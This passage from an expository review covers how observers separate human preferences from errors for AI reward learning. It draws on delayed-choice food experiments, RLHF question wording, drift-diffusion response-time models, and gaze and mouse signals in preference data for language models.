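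In the driver's case, an expert might be a taxi driver who knows both roads well. But taxi drivers earn more by finishing trips quickly, so their choice of the fast road is poor evidence that a commuter who takes the river road is mistaken.

### Choosing for a later date

Delay is harder to judge. Infante and colleagues used a snack experiment from Read and van Leeuwen's *Predicting Hunger* (1998) to show that present hunger affects orders for next week. The 200 participants, who worked for firms in Amsterdam, could also change their minds when the snack arrived, and they chose far more unhealthy snacks then than they had in advance.

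Read and van Leeuwen explain the reversal with a simple form of hyperbolic discounting. In their example, the healthy snack brings 25 units of benefit at first and 200 later, while the unhealthy one brings 100 both times. The person counts any benefit that isn't immediate at half its value.

| When the person chooses | Healthy snack | Unhealthy snack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the day | 25 + ½ × 200 = 125 | 100 + ½ × 100 = 150 |
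| In advance | ½ × (25 + 200) = 112.5 | ½ × (100 + 100) = 100 |

The numbers are the same whether the halving belongs to the planner or to the reward function. The choice on the day is an error if the halving belongs to the planner, but if it belongs to the reward function, because the person really does care more about the present, the choice is right by the standards they hold that day.

Medical Xpress' *Making snack food choices* (2008) describes another Dutch study, in which about half the participants said they would choose an apple or a banana over a candy bar or a waffle. A week later, 27% switched to an unhealthy snack, while over 90% of those who had intended to eat an unhealthy snack kept to their choice. Random changes of mind would have gone about equally in both directions. But the first answer was only a statement of intention, so the two answers differed both in timing and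 in whether the choice was real.

In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) used real orders throughout. They ran a free grocery delivery program for 389 customers in low-income parts of Chicago and Los Angeles, who didn't know they were in an experiment. Customers ordered from a list of 20 foods a week ahead. The delivery person then brought the order and other foods, and made a surprise offer of up to four exchanges. Customers could have ordered any of the resulting combinations in advance, but 46% exchanged at least one item. Their final choices contained fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories.

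Sadoff and colleagues call the usual practice of siding with the advance choice "simply tradition". They estimated how much customers valued different qualities of food, first from the advance orders and then from the choices at the door. For the median customer who exchanged food, exchanging reduced the value of their food by about 5% according to the first estimate and increased it by about the same amount according to the second.

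To choose between the first two estimates, the researchers made a third using only the foods that customers had treated the same way both times. By this estimate, exchanging foods made half of the customers who did it worse off. This assumes that people value the foods they exchanged for the same qualities as the foods they never exchanged, which may not be true of the foods that tempt them.

### Asking people how they want to choose

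An observer can also ask drivers about the process of choosing, such as whether they would want a reminder that the fast road has reopened, or would like the car to drive past the bakery without stopping. The first question is about information and the second is about temptation. A yes to either suggests that something about the driver's usual way of choosing doesn't serve them.

The grocery experiment included an offer of this kind. Before later deliveries, customers could give up the chance to make exchanges, and 53% did. Those who had made exchanges earlier were less likely to accept (44%) than those who hadn't (60%). About a fifth of all customers had therefore changed an order and then chosen to prevent further changes. Treating their exchanges as mistakes fits what they wanted for themselves. The others who made exchanges may have been happy with them or may not have expected to be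 tempted again. Sadoff and colleagues suspect that the people with the largest self-control problems are the least aware of them.

The timing of the question also matters. Customers had to decide before the food arrived, when they were in much the same position as when they ordered. Similarly, a driver asked about the bakery in the evening answers at a time when they prefer to skip it, and might answer differently at the bakery door.

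An assistant could limit its interventions to cases where the standards mostly agree. Sadoff and colleagues estimated that holding everyone to their advance orders would make about 15% of people worse off judged by their advance choices, and about 30% judged by their choices at the door. If the rule applied only to people whose exchanges looked harmful by the third standard, those figures would fall to 0.2% and 7%.

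### Rewording the question

Many AI systems learn from people's comparisons of two courses of behavior, such as two short paths through a game. People are usually asked "Which do you prefer?", which they can interpret in more than one way, such as which outcome was better or which decisions were better. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket may have been a bad decision in both cases. A learning algorithm has to assume which comparison the person made.

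Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change people's answers to fit the algorithm's assumption. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Participants learned a game in which a van usually loses a point for each move, gains a point for collecting a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long. Suppose two of the paths look like this:

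| Path | Score so far | Best possible score from there on | Best possible final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Away from the destination, collecting two coins | −1 | 42 | 41 |
| Straight toward the destination | −3 | 48 | 45 |

If an algorithm assumes that people compare the scores earned so far, it predicts that they will prefer the coins. If it assumes that they compare the best possible final scores, and so judge the quality of the decisions, it predicts that they will prefer the direct path. An algorithm that assumes the wrong comparison will learn the wrong reward.

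The researchers tried to move people toward each kind of comparison by displaying the relevant numbers, training people to calculate them, or changing only the question. Some participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Change | Answers based on score so far | Answers based on best possible final score |
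| --- | --- | --- |
| Displaying the numbers | Significant increase | Significant increase |
| Training in the same game | Significant increase | Significant increase |
| Training in one game, testing in another | Significant increase | No meaningful change |
| Rewording the question | Small but significant increase | Small increase, not significant |

The samples were small except when the researchers displayed the numbers. In the rewording experiment, the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants for inattention or poor understanding of the game, which left nine people in each group. Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random jumps, a question designed to encourage one kind of comparison significantly increased another.

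Whether these changes remove errors or shape preferences depends on where the reward comes from. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught everyone the same point values, so the changes affected how people turned a known reward into an answer, not the reward itself. But answers can fit the algorithm's assumption better without containing fewer errors. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, people trained on the score so far gave an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on the best possible final score. The answers based on the score so far also led to a worse reward function than untrained people's answers did, which the researchers attribute to limits on what such comparisons can reveal about the reward.

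Rewording a question mainly clears up misunderstandings about what the person is judging. This is useful because such misunderstandings can look just like errors in the data. Training also teaches people to ignore certain considerations. This is harmless in a game with fixed points, but nobody can give the driver the point values for their own commute. If we trained the driver to prefer whichever route allows the earliest arrival, their answers would become more consistent but would no longer reflect how they feel about the river. Even asking "Which route reflects better decision-making?" might encourage the driver to say whatever sounds sensible.

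### How far answers differ from real choices

People don't always do what they say they would do, and economists have most often measured this gap by comparing what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reviewed 159 comparisons from 50 papers and found that hypothetical amounts were on average 3.2 times the real ones. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* found a ratio of about two, using 462 observations from 87 studies. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* found that people overstated what they would pay by only 21% on average, with larger gaps for expensive and specialty products.

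Exaggeration can make an error look like a preference. Suppose we know from the driver's other choices that saving ten minutes is worth $2 to them. If they say they would pay $3 for the river view, the slow road looks sensible. If they would really pay only half that, or $1.50, the view doesn't justify the extra time.

We can't halve every answer, because the gap varies so much between studies. Researchers have tried warning people that they tend to exaggerate, a method known as "cheap talk", and adjusting for how certain people are of their answers. Asking indirectly doesn't solve the problem either. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods overstated real willingness to pay more than direct questions did, contrary to conventional wisdom.

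Economists call this gap "hypothetical bias", which implies that the real choice is the correct one. That is reasonable for payments, since people can exaggerate in a survey without having to pay. It is less obvious when temptation is involved. If a driver says "I'd skip the bakery" and then stops there, many people would trust the answer more than the choice.

### When the scenario leaves things out

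A hypothetical question such as "Which road would you take next Tuesday?" leaves out the weather, the traffic and whether the driver will be running late. Someone who has to name one road must guess these details or ignore them. Manski proposed in 1999 that researchers instead ask people how likely they would be to choose each option. Blass, Lach and Manski later developed the method and were the first to apply it to data. *Capturing preferences under incomplete scenarios using elicited choice probabilities* (2011) extends their work.

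Suppose the driver gives an 80% chance of taking the slow road. In the economists' version of the Boltzmann model, the randomness can stand for circumstances that the driver will know on Tuesday but doesn't know yet. The forecast can then replace a record of actual trips. As before, with β at 0.3 per minute, the slow road is worth about 4.6 minutes more than the fast one. If the driver had just answered "the slow road", we would have learned only that the difference was probably positive.

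A second question lets us estimate β instead of assuming it. Suppose the driver says the chance would fall to 47% if the slow road took forty-five minutes instead of forty. Five extra minutes lower the log-odds by about 1.5, so β is about 0.3 per minute.

But a driver's forecast includes the mistakes they expect to make. A driver who loves the river might say 80%, and so might one who expects to give in to the bakery four mornings out of five. The observer can try to tell these drivers apart by also asking, "How often would you want to take the slow road?" A driver who answers "never" regards those trips as errors, at least when answering.

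## Response times

An observer can also learn from how long the driver takes to decide, without asking any questions. Someone who turns onto the slow road immediately probably sees a bigger difference between the roads than someone who hesitates at the junction for ten seconds.

### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists and neuroscientists usually use the drift-diffusion model to explain why close choices take longer. In this model, a person deciding between two options keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at zero. The total drifts toward the better option at an average rate v, which represents the difference in value between the options, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses the better option if the total reaches a, and the worse one if it reaches −a. The boundary a represents caution, because someone with a higher a waits for more evidence.

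If the noise has a variance of 1 per second, the probability P of choosing the better option and the mean decision time are

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)),

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av),

where tanh(av) equals 2P − 1. The first formula is the Boltzmann model with β = 2a, so a person with a higher β is simply more cautious.

There is a simple relationship between the two formulas. When the decision ends, the total is at a with probability P and at −a otherwise, so its average is a(2P − 1). The noise averages out to zero, so the average final total must also equal v times the mean time. Therefore

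(2P − 1) / mean time = v/a.

Suppose two people both choose the better option 73% of the time.

| | Hasty person | Careful person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength of preference, v | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Caution, a | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of choosing the better option | 73% | 73% |
| Mean decision time | 0.92 seconds | 3.70 seconds |
| (2P − 1) / mean time | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Their choices reveal only the product av, which is 0.5 for both, so choices alone can't distinguish a hasty person with a strong preference from a careful person with a weak one. The last row gives v/a. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) points out that combining estimates of av and v/a recovers both v and a. Multiplying av by v/a gives v², which is 0.25 for the hasty person and 0.0625 for the careful one.

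This comparison assumes that both people's evidence is equally noisy. If we doubled someone's v, a and noise, their choices and response times would stay the same. Response times therefore can't distinguish the original person from this one, who cares twice as much about the outcome but has evidence that is twice as noisy.

### What times reveal about noisy choices

The drift-diffusion model makes detailed assumptions about the decision process. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that response times can reveal preferences under weaker assumptions.

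Suppose the driver's feelings about the two roads vary. On six mornings out of ten, the slow road is better for them by 1 unit of reward, and on the other four, the fast road is better by 2. If they always choose the road that is better that morning, they take the slow road 60% of the time, although the fast road is worth 0.2 units more on average. An observer using the Boltzmann model would wrongly infer that the slow road is better on average, because the model assumes the variation is symmetric. Without some assumption about the shape of the variation, an observer can't tell from choice frequencies which option is better on average.

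Response times help if people choose faster when the difference between the options is larger. In this example, the driver chooses the fast road quickly and the slow road slowly, which suggests that the preference for the fast road is stronger when it occurs. The general result is that a person prefers x to y on average if

F_y(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F_x(t) for every time t,

where p is the probability of choosing x, and F_x(t) is the share of x choices that the person makes within time t. In other words, whatever deadline we pick, the person must have chosen x by then at least as often as y. The slow road fails this test because the quickest choices all favor the fast road. The fast road fails too, because the driver chooses the slow road more often overall. The test therefore gives no answer in this case, which is better than the wrong answer.

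The result relies on three assumptions:

- The person chooses whichever option seems better at that moment.
- The random variation averages out to zero, so the average difference is the person's preference.
- Choices get faster as the momentary difference grows, and the relationship is the same whichever option is ahead.

The observer doesn't need to know how quickly response times fall as the difference between the options grows. If the variation is symmetric, the test always finds the right preference, so an observer who believes the Boltzmann model loses nothing by using the test. The test also works on data from a drift-diffusion model.

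If the observer assumes symmetry, response times can also reveal preferences between options that the person never compared. Suppose the driver chooses the river road over the fast road slowly, but over a hilly road quickly. The river road's advantage over the fast road must be smaller than its advantage over the hilly one, so the driver prefers the fast road to the hilly one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the observer should compare a particular percentile of the times rather than the averages. If someone chooses an option with probability p, that percentile is the time within which they make a fraction (1 − p)/p of those choices. For an option they choose 80% of the time, it is the time within which they make the fastest quarter of those choices.

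The second assumption is normative, because it defines the preference as the average of what the person feels at the moment of choice. Any influence that always pushes those feelings in the same direction is therefore counted as part of the preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that their test might help when people's answers depend on how a choice is presented. If the driver's choices pass the test with one ordering of the route list and fail it with the other, the observer could trust the choices that passed. But if the choices pass under both orderings and favor a different road under each, the test supports two contradictory preferences. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) applies related methods to other questions, including whether extra income adds less happiness as people get richer.

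### Adding times to reward learning

When someone nearly always chooses the same option, their choices reveal little about how strongly they prefer it. With a at 1, raising v from 2 to 3 increases the chance of choosing the better option from 98.2% to 99.8%, so an observer would need hundreds of choices to notice the difference. But the mean response time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 seconds to 0.33.

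*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that when rewards are linear in an option's features, the error in rewards estimated from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times makes it grow much more slowly. But the formula for v/a needs the mean response time for each pair of options, and most datasets contain each pair only once. A system therefore has to estimate the mean from similar pairs, and if its estimate is too low, it will overestimate the strength of the preference.

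They therefore train the reward model to minimize

(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)².

Y is 1 or −1 depending on the choice, T is the recorded time, t is the estimated mean time, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, and r is the estimate being learned. If r equals r₀, t cancels out and only the recorded time remains. Small errors in t and r₀ therefore have very little effect on the final result.

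One experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. Training on choices and response times consistently beat training on choices alone, but both the choices and the times were simulated. An existing model supplied the "true" rewards, and a drift-diffusion process generated the decisions. The experiment shows that the method works if people decide as the drift-diffusion model assumes, but it doesn't test whether they do.

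Echenique and colleagues use a different method, which avoids estimating a mean time for each pair. For each choice z, coded as 1 or −1, and its time T, they minimize

T × g²/2 − z × g,

where g is the model's estimate of v/a. On average, the best g is the mean choice divided by the mean time. This still works if people start each decision leaning randomly toward one option, provided the leanings average out to zero.

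They tested the method on data from 100 people who chose between a smaller amount of money immediately and $10 after a delay. For each person, they trained a model on 100 choices and predicted about 40 more. The model trained on choices and response times got 6.3% of the predictions wrong, compared with 7.5% for the model trained on choices alone. Including response times also raised the estimated discount factor for almost 90% of people, so they seemed to care slightly more about delayed money. The more accurate predictions are a reason to trust the new estimates as descriptions of behavior, but they don't show whether a person's remaining impatience is a preference or a failure of self-control.

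Response times may be most useful when a system knows little about a person. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained a small language model, GPT-2, to predict a person's choices from a few examples, without retraining it for each person. The data came from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods and would receive one food at random from the chosen pair. With 16 examples from people it had not seen in training, the model predicted 63.1% of choices correctly without response times and 70.5% with them. With four examples, adding response times raised accuracy only from 58.1% to 60.5%.

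In simulations, adding response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar kinds of people from 69.4% to 87.5% and lowered it slightly for familiar kinds, from 92.5% to 90.5%. Sun and colleagues prove that learning from choices alone can fail for new people even with unlimited examples. The proof covers a simplified model that applies one fixed linear rule to everybody's choices. It doesn't show that choices lack the information, since choice frequencies reveal av.

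### Ranking times instead of measuring them

All these methods use a formula to connect time with preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), however, assumes only that when the same person makes several choices under similar conditions, the quicker ones tend to express stronger preferences. It sorts the comparisons within each group, such as all those by one annotator, from fastest to slowest, and trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to the faster ones. An annotator who is slow at everything therefore doesn't appear to have weak preferences.

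On simulated data, this matched the accuracy of a standard method with 61–83% as many comparisons. The researchers then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI-written answers, with four people judging each pair. Response times were not a useful signal there. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked the comparisons by how strongly the four annotators agreed, rather than by response time, the reward model scored 3 percentage points higher than the standard method on a separate benchmark.

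They suggest that response times did not help because the recorded time also covered rating the strength of the preference, judging several qualities and justifying the answers. This result is the most relevant to training language models because it uses real times from people judging text, and it suggests that the gains in simpler experiments may not carry over. A dataset that records the moment of choice separately would be a fairer test.

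### Averaging people who differ

Companies often pool choices from many anonymous annotators, and the majority choice can then differ from the average preference. Suppose 70% of annotators mildly prefer answer A, with v at 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer answer B, with v at 1.5 in the other direction. If everyone's a is 1, people choose A about 53% of the time, although the average preference is 0.1 in favor of B. Response times hint at the stronger preference for B, since choices of B take 0.73 seconds on average and choices of A take 0.92.

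Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that the average preference can be recovered from choices and response times even if each person makes only one choice. Their method weights each choice according to its response time and then averages the weighted choices. It can estimate *a* from the overall distribution of response times, so *a* doesn't have to be known in advance.

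A test of the new method used 13,793 choices from 98 people in the same money experiment, without identifying who made each choice. The aim was to recover the average of the preferences estimated separately for each person. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match in direction, the new method reached about 0.998, while a standard model using only choices leveled off at 0.993–0.994. That is a small improvement on an already very good result, though the gap could be larger where people disagree more. The target average also came from the participants' choices, so the test shows how well the method handles data pooled across people, not whether it found what they really wanted.

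The main weakness is the assumption that everyone is equally cautious. If some annotators are hasty, their speed will look like strong preference, and their opinions will get too much weight in the average. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and over time. The method also treats a given v as the same strength of preference in everybody, so it may give too much weight to people who think more clearly than others.

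### Other reasons people are slow

A recorded response time includes reading the options and pressing a button as well as deciding. If the hasty person from the first example spends two seconds reading before they start to decide, their average recorded time is 2.92 seconds instead of 0.92. An observer who ignores the reading time will estimate a at 1.78 instead of 1, and v at 0.28 instead of 0.5, so the hasty person will look careful and almost indifferent.

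Subtracting a constant works reasonably well if every pair of options takes about the same time to read. It doesn't work when AI-written answers vary widely in length, because people will be slow to choose between two long answers even if one is much better. Sawarni and colleagues show that their method is fairly insensitive to small mistakes about reading time, but note that reading time may depend on the text.

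Fatigue and skill can also change response times when preferences are the same. A tired annotator may slow down because they find it harder to concentrate, or speed up because they want to finish. An expert may spot a factual error in seconds, while a novice who cares equally about accuracy may need a minute. Comparing each person only with themselves removes stable differences in speed, and comparing choices within one session reduces the effect of fatigue. Neither comparison helps if an expert is quick on some topics and slow on others. Some researchers use a version of the drift-diffusion model in which the evidence also depends on where the person is looking.

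### Quick, consistent mistakes

In the drift-diffusion model, v measures how strongly the evidence in a driver's mind favors a road. If a driver wrongly believes that the fast road is closed, the slow road looks much better, so v is large and the driver chooses quickly and consistently. A driver who takes the slow road because they love the river would do the same. Response times therefore don't show whether the evidence in the driver's mind is true.

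Habit can also look like preference. Suppose a driver gets equal value from both roads but begins each decision leaning toward the slow one, so the total starts at 0.6 instead of zero. If a is 1, this driver takes the slow road 80% of the time. The table compares this driver with two who have no such habit.

| Why the driver takes the slow road 80% of the time | Mean time when choosing the slow road | Mean time when choosing the fast road | v that the formulas give |
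| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes the river | 0.87 seconds | 0.87 seconds | 0.69 |
| Wrongly thinks the fast road is often closed | 0.87 seconds | 0.87 seconds | 0.69 |
| Gets equal value from both, but has a habit | 0.48 seconds | 1.28 seconds | 0.81 |

The driver with no preference appears to have the strongest preference. Their choices also pass the test from *Time Will Tell*, because by any deadline they have chosen the slow road more often. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulses and biases complicate the interpretation of response times. The difference between the two mean times is only weak evidence that something other than value is involved, because ordinary random variation in how the driver feels can also make the less common choice slower.

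Some economists interpret speed in almost the opposite way. Echenique and colleagues describe work by Rubinstein that uses response times to distinguish instinctive choices from those that require reasoning, and deliberate answers from mistakes. On that view, a driver who turns toward the bakery immediately may be acting on impulse. A reward-learning system would instead infer that the driver strongly prefers pastry. Both interpretations are plausible, so the observer needs other evidence to choose between them.

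Response times are therefore useful for separating weak preferences from random error, but not for finding systematic error. Even with random error, they don't always show which choices were wrong. In the basic drift-diffusion model, a person facing the same two options takes equally long on average whether they choose the better or the worse one, so a slow choice is no more likely to be a mistake than a quick one. When comparing choices across different pairs of options, a slower choice suggests that the options were close in value and that the person could easily have chosen the other one.

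The impossibility theorem still applies to response times, since the driver's policy can include how long each choice takes. The usual normative assumption, that faster choices reflect stronger preferences, fails for the driver who is certain that the road is closed.

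## Gaze, brain and body signals

A driver who takes the slow road every morning may never have looked at the sign that shows both travel times. Their choices and response times would not reveal this, but eye tracking might.

### What a missing glance shows

Suppose a driver who cares about time takes the slow road on 10% of the mornings when they look at the sign and 80% of the mornings when they don't. A driver who doesn't care about time takes it on 80% of mornings either way. An observer who initially considers the two types of driver equally likely sees the driver take the slow road.

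| What the observer knows about the driver's eyes | Probability that the driver doesn't care about time |
| --- | --- |
| The driver looked at the sign | 89% |
| The driver didn't look at it | 50% |
| Nothing, except that half of all drivers look | 64% |

A driver's choice of a slow road isn't evidence of how they value time if they never looked at the faster one. An observer without gaze data would mistake some of this inattention for a preference. Banerjee and colleagues had to infer from driving alone what simulated drivers overlooked, and gaze data could replace part of that inference with a measurement.

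The calculation assumes that both drivers are equally likely to look, but people who care about time have more reason to look for the sign. If 70% of them look and only 30% of the others do, a driver who doesn't look and takes the slow road is 70% likely not to care. In *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021) calculated that, to choose well, a person should look at options whose estimated value is both high and uncertain. A person may therefore not look at an option because they have already judged it to be poor.

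People may also judge an option without looking directly at it. In *Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes*, two animals chose between options with a joystick. Their first glance typically landed within 170 milliseconds, and its direction already depended strongly on what the options were worth. People can also look at something without attending to it, as when a driver's eyes rest on a sign while their mind is elsewhere. Gaze is good evidence of attention, but an observer still needs an observation model to infer attention from gaze.

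### The attention-weighted model

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, built gaze into the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary. In their version, the option the person isn't looking at counts for less:

looking left: change in evidence = d × (left − θ × right) + noise,

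looking right: change in evidence = d × (θ × left − right) + noise.

"Left" and "right" are the values of the two options, d sets the speed, and θ is a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means gaze makes no difference. The researchers tested the model on hungry people who rated 70 snacks and then chose between pairs of them. The best fit was θ = 0.3, so the snack they weren't looking at lost 70% of its value.

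Suppose the left snack is worth 6 and the right one 5. Ignoring d and the noise, the evidence moves by 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 toward the left snack while the person looks left, and by 5 − 1.8 = 3.2 toward the right snack while they look right. The evidence favors the left snack if they divide their time equally, but it favors the right snack, the worse option, if they look at it more than about 58% of the time.

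This lets an observer correct for attention. If someone picks the snack on the right after looking mostly at it, the observer can use the model to attribute the choice to where they looked and still infer that they value the snack on the left more. *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* applies the same idea to generosity. Its model gives each person separate weights for their own payoff, the other person's payoff and fairness, and uses recorded gaze to estimate those weights independently of attention's influence. The paper notes that this is hard because preferences guide attention, which then affects the choices from which researchers infer the preferences.

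The correction depends on the normative assumption that the weights are what the person wants and the influence of gaze is a distortion. It also assumes that gaze really has the influence the model gives it.

### Does looking change value or follow it?

People tend to choose what they look at longer. *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* describes the original experiment, in which this happened even between two snacks that people had rated equally. One explanation is that looking at an option makes it seem more valuable, which Pleskac (2023) calls the attention-induced valuation hypothesis. Another is that people look at an option because they have already decided to take it.

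In *Looking Time Predicts Choice but Not Aesthetic Value*, 20 people picked the more "organic" of two objects. They spent 35% of the time looking at the one they picked and 29% looking at the other, but how attractive they had earlier rated the objects made no significant difference to how long they looked. When people choose which of two snacks to reject, they look more at the one they like less, so a system that treated looking time as liking would get their preferences backward.

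Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, tested the attention-weighted model against data from several snack experiments. Krajbich had helped create the model, which makes the result more striking. The researchers examined two of its predictions:

- **The last look should matter more when both snacks are good.** A 70% discount takes more from a large value than from a small one. In four datasets, the link between the last look and the choice did not grow with the snacks' combined value.
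- **People who choose the snack they rated lower should have looked at it for especially long.** On this model, extra attention is what usually makes the worse snack win. In seven datasets, the gap in looking time between the chosen and unchosen snack was about the same whether or not the choice matched the ratings.

They proposed an alternative in which gaze has no effect on the decision. The person silently commits to a snack, looks at it about a third of a second later, and then presses the key. This explains why people usually look last at what they choose. It also predicts that they should keep turning toward the chosen snack just after pressing the key, and they did.

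But this model also fails, because it underestimates how well looking time predicts choice and can't explain why a longer first look at a snack made people more likely to choose it, even when they then looked at the other one. A combination of the two models still made the wrong prediction about choices that went against the ratings. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze probably reflects both the decision and its aftermath. They also acknowledge that the ratings may be noisy, in which case some choices that looked inconsistent were really what the person wanted.

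Experiments that control where people look can test whether gaze itself affects decisions. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, found that directing people's attention biased their judgments of what they saw, as the attention-weighted model predicts. For choices between consumer products, Zylberberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such manipulations typically shifted the chance of choosing an option only 2–4 percentage points away from 50%.

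*Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects* (Le Pelley and Newell, 2026) tested whether gaze could change people's attitude to risk. In two experiments, 217 students chose between a certain number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number. The computer tracked their eyes and interrupted them with "choose now" when they had looked at a target option for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other for at least 250. They were therefore nearly always looking at the target when interrupted. The computer adjusted the points after each choice until the person was indifferent between the two options.

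People valued a guaranteed 100 points the same as a 50% chance of 266 points when the risky option was the target, and the same as a 50% chance of 283 when the safe option was the target. They had looked at the target more recently, but not for longer overall. Since the experimenters had picked the target in advance, a decision people had already made can't explain the difference.

The effect is real but small, and it doesn't show which answer is right. If the timing of the interruption has nothing to do with what people want, at least one of the two answers is slightly wrong. Following Bernheim's approach to inconsistent choices, an observer might say only that the person needs between 266 and 283 points to accept the gamble.

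In reward learning, correcting too much for gaze may be a greater danger than correcting too little. If a driver decides on the river road and then gazes at it on the screen, a model with θ at 0.3 will attribute part of a real preference to the gazing. The small effects of gaze in controlled experiments suggest that corrections for how long someone looked should also be small. The case for discounting a choice is stronger when the person never looked at one of the options, because they may not have known what it offered.

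### Gaze in feedback to language models

Several groups have tried adding gaze data to the preference data used to train language models. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of 24 people in a laboratory as they read and compared pairs of answers to 360 prompts. Readers spent slightly longer per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones (about 0.2 standard deviations).

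"Preferred" here means preferred by the dataset's original labelers, not by the readers whose eyes the researchers tracked. The result shows that people read the less preferred answers a little more slowly, perhaps because those answers were confusing. It doesn't show whether slow reading predicts a reader's own choice, or whether either group chose by mistake.

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) uses predicted gaze instead of recordings from the people who judged the answers, because eye trackers are expensive. Its method, GazeReward, uses a separate model to predict how long a typical reader would look at each word of an answer, and gives these predictions to the reward model along with the text. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) refines this method by spreading each word's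 predicted reading time over its neighbors, since readers take in some text on either side of the word they are looking at.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, instead recorded real behavior outside the laboratory. Their data covers 1,336 tasks by 59 online workers and includes mouse movements and gaze estimated from ordinary webcams. The table shows how often each method's reward model picked the answer that people preferred.

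| Method and data | Comparison model | With the added signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GazeReward, OASST1 | 65.9% | 70.2% |
| GazeReward, HelpSteer2 | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Lee and colleagues, OASST1 | 69.2%, already using predicted gaze | 74.8% |
| Lee and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | 59.5%, already using predicted gaze | 62.6% |
| Lee and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 65.7%, already using predicted gaze | 74.2% |
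| Chang and colleagues, pairs of answers | 55% | 64% |

The first five rows can't separate errors from preferences because predicted gaze depends only on the text. It is the same for an annotator who read every word and one who clicked at random. It can still help a reward model detect useful features of an answer, though its resemblance to human reading may matter little for this. People take in more text to the right of where they are looking than to the left, but when Lee and colleagues spread reading time equally in both directions, accuracy fell only from 74.8% to 74.2%.

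The last row does use information about individual people. Most of it came from the mouse, because people have to scroll to read a long answer. Accuracy was 62.7% without gaze data and 60.9% without mouse data. These figures may be somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues used the whole dataset to select the 50 most useful features before testing on parts of it. Accuracy with all the features was 60.7%.

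The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and another AI scored the results out of ten. Training on predictions from the text alone raised the average score by 0.12. Predictions that also used mouse data raised it by 0.35, but adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, apparently because webcam gaze data is noisy. Training on the workers' own choices raised the average score by only 0.11.

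The predictions based on mouse data probably worked better than the workers' choices because they came with a level of confidence, so training could give more weight to the clearer cases. Chang and colleagues favor this explanation. It is less likely that the mouse data revealed what workers really wanted better than their choices did, because the reward model learned to predict those choices, including any systematic mistakes. If workers scroll to the end of long answers and then choose them because length looks impressive, scrolling will predict the choice very well and the mistake will remain.

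### Gaze as a sign of doubt

Gaze may be more useful for finding labels that people were unsure about. *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) recorded the gaze of 30 people across 1,800 choices between AI-generated images and had them rate their confidence after each choice.

The last place a person looked predicted their choice 76% of the time. This is of little use to a system that already records the choice, and much of the link may reflect a decision the person had already made. The other gaze measurements alone predicted 68% of choices.

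The number of times people looked back and forth between the images was the most useful measurement for predicting their confidence. It distinguished high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common category. People also switched more often per second when they were unsure, so the number of switches didn't just reflect how long they took.

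A training system could use this to give less weight to hesitant choices, which are more likely to contain random errors. But someone might pick an image without hesitating and not notice that a hand has six fingers. To find that error, the system would need to know whether the person looked at the hand. Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't analyze gaze in this much detail, but they suggest doing so as a next step.

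The same check would be harder for text. Readers in the OASST-ETC study didn't look directly at about half of the words, so one skipped word means very little. A skipped paragraph, especially one with a factual error, would be much better evidence that an annotator's approval was a mistake.

### Brain signals when something goes wrong

*Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis, 2025) notes that work on language models has made more progress with gaze than with brain recordings, which are harder to collect and interpret. But brain recordings, unlike gaze, capture a response to the mistake itself.

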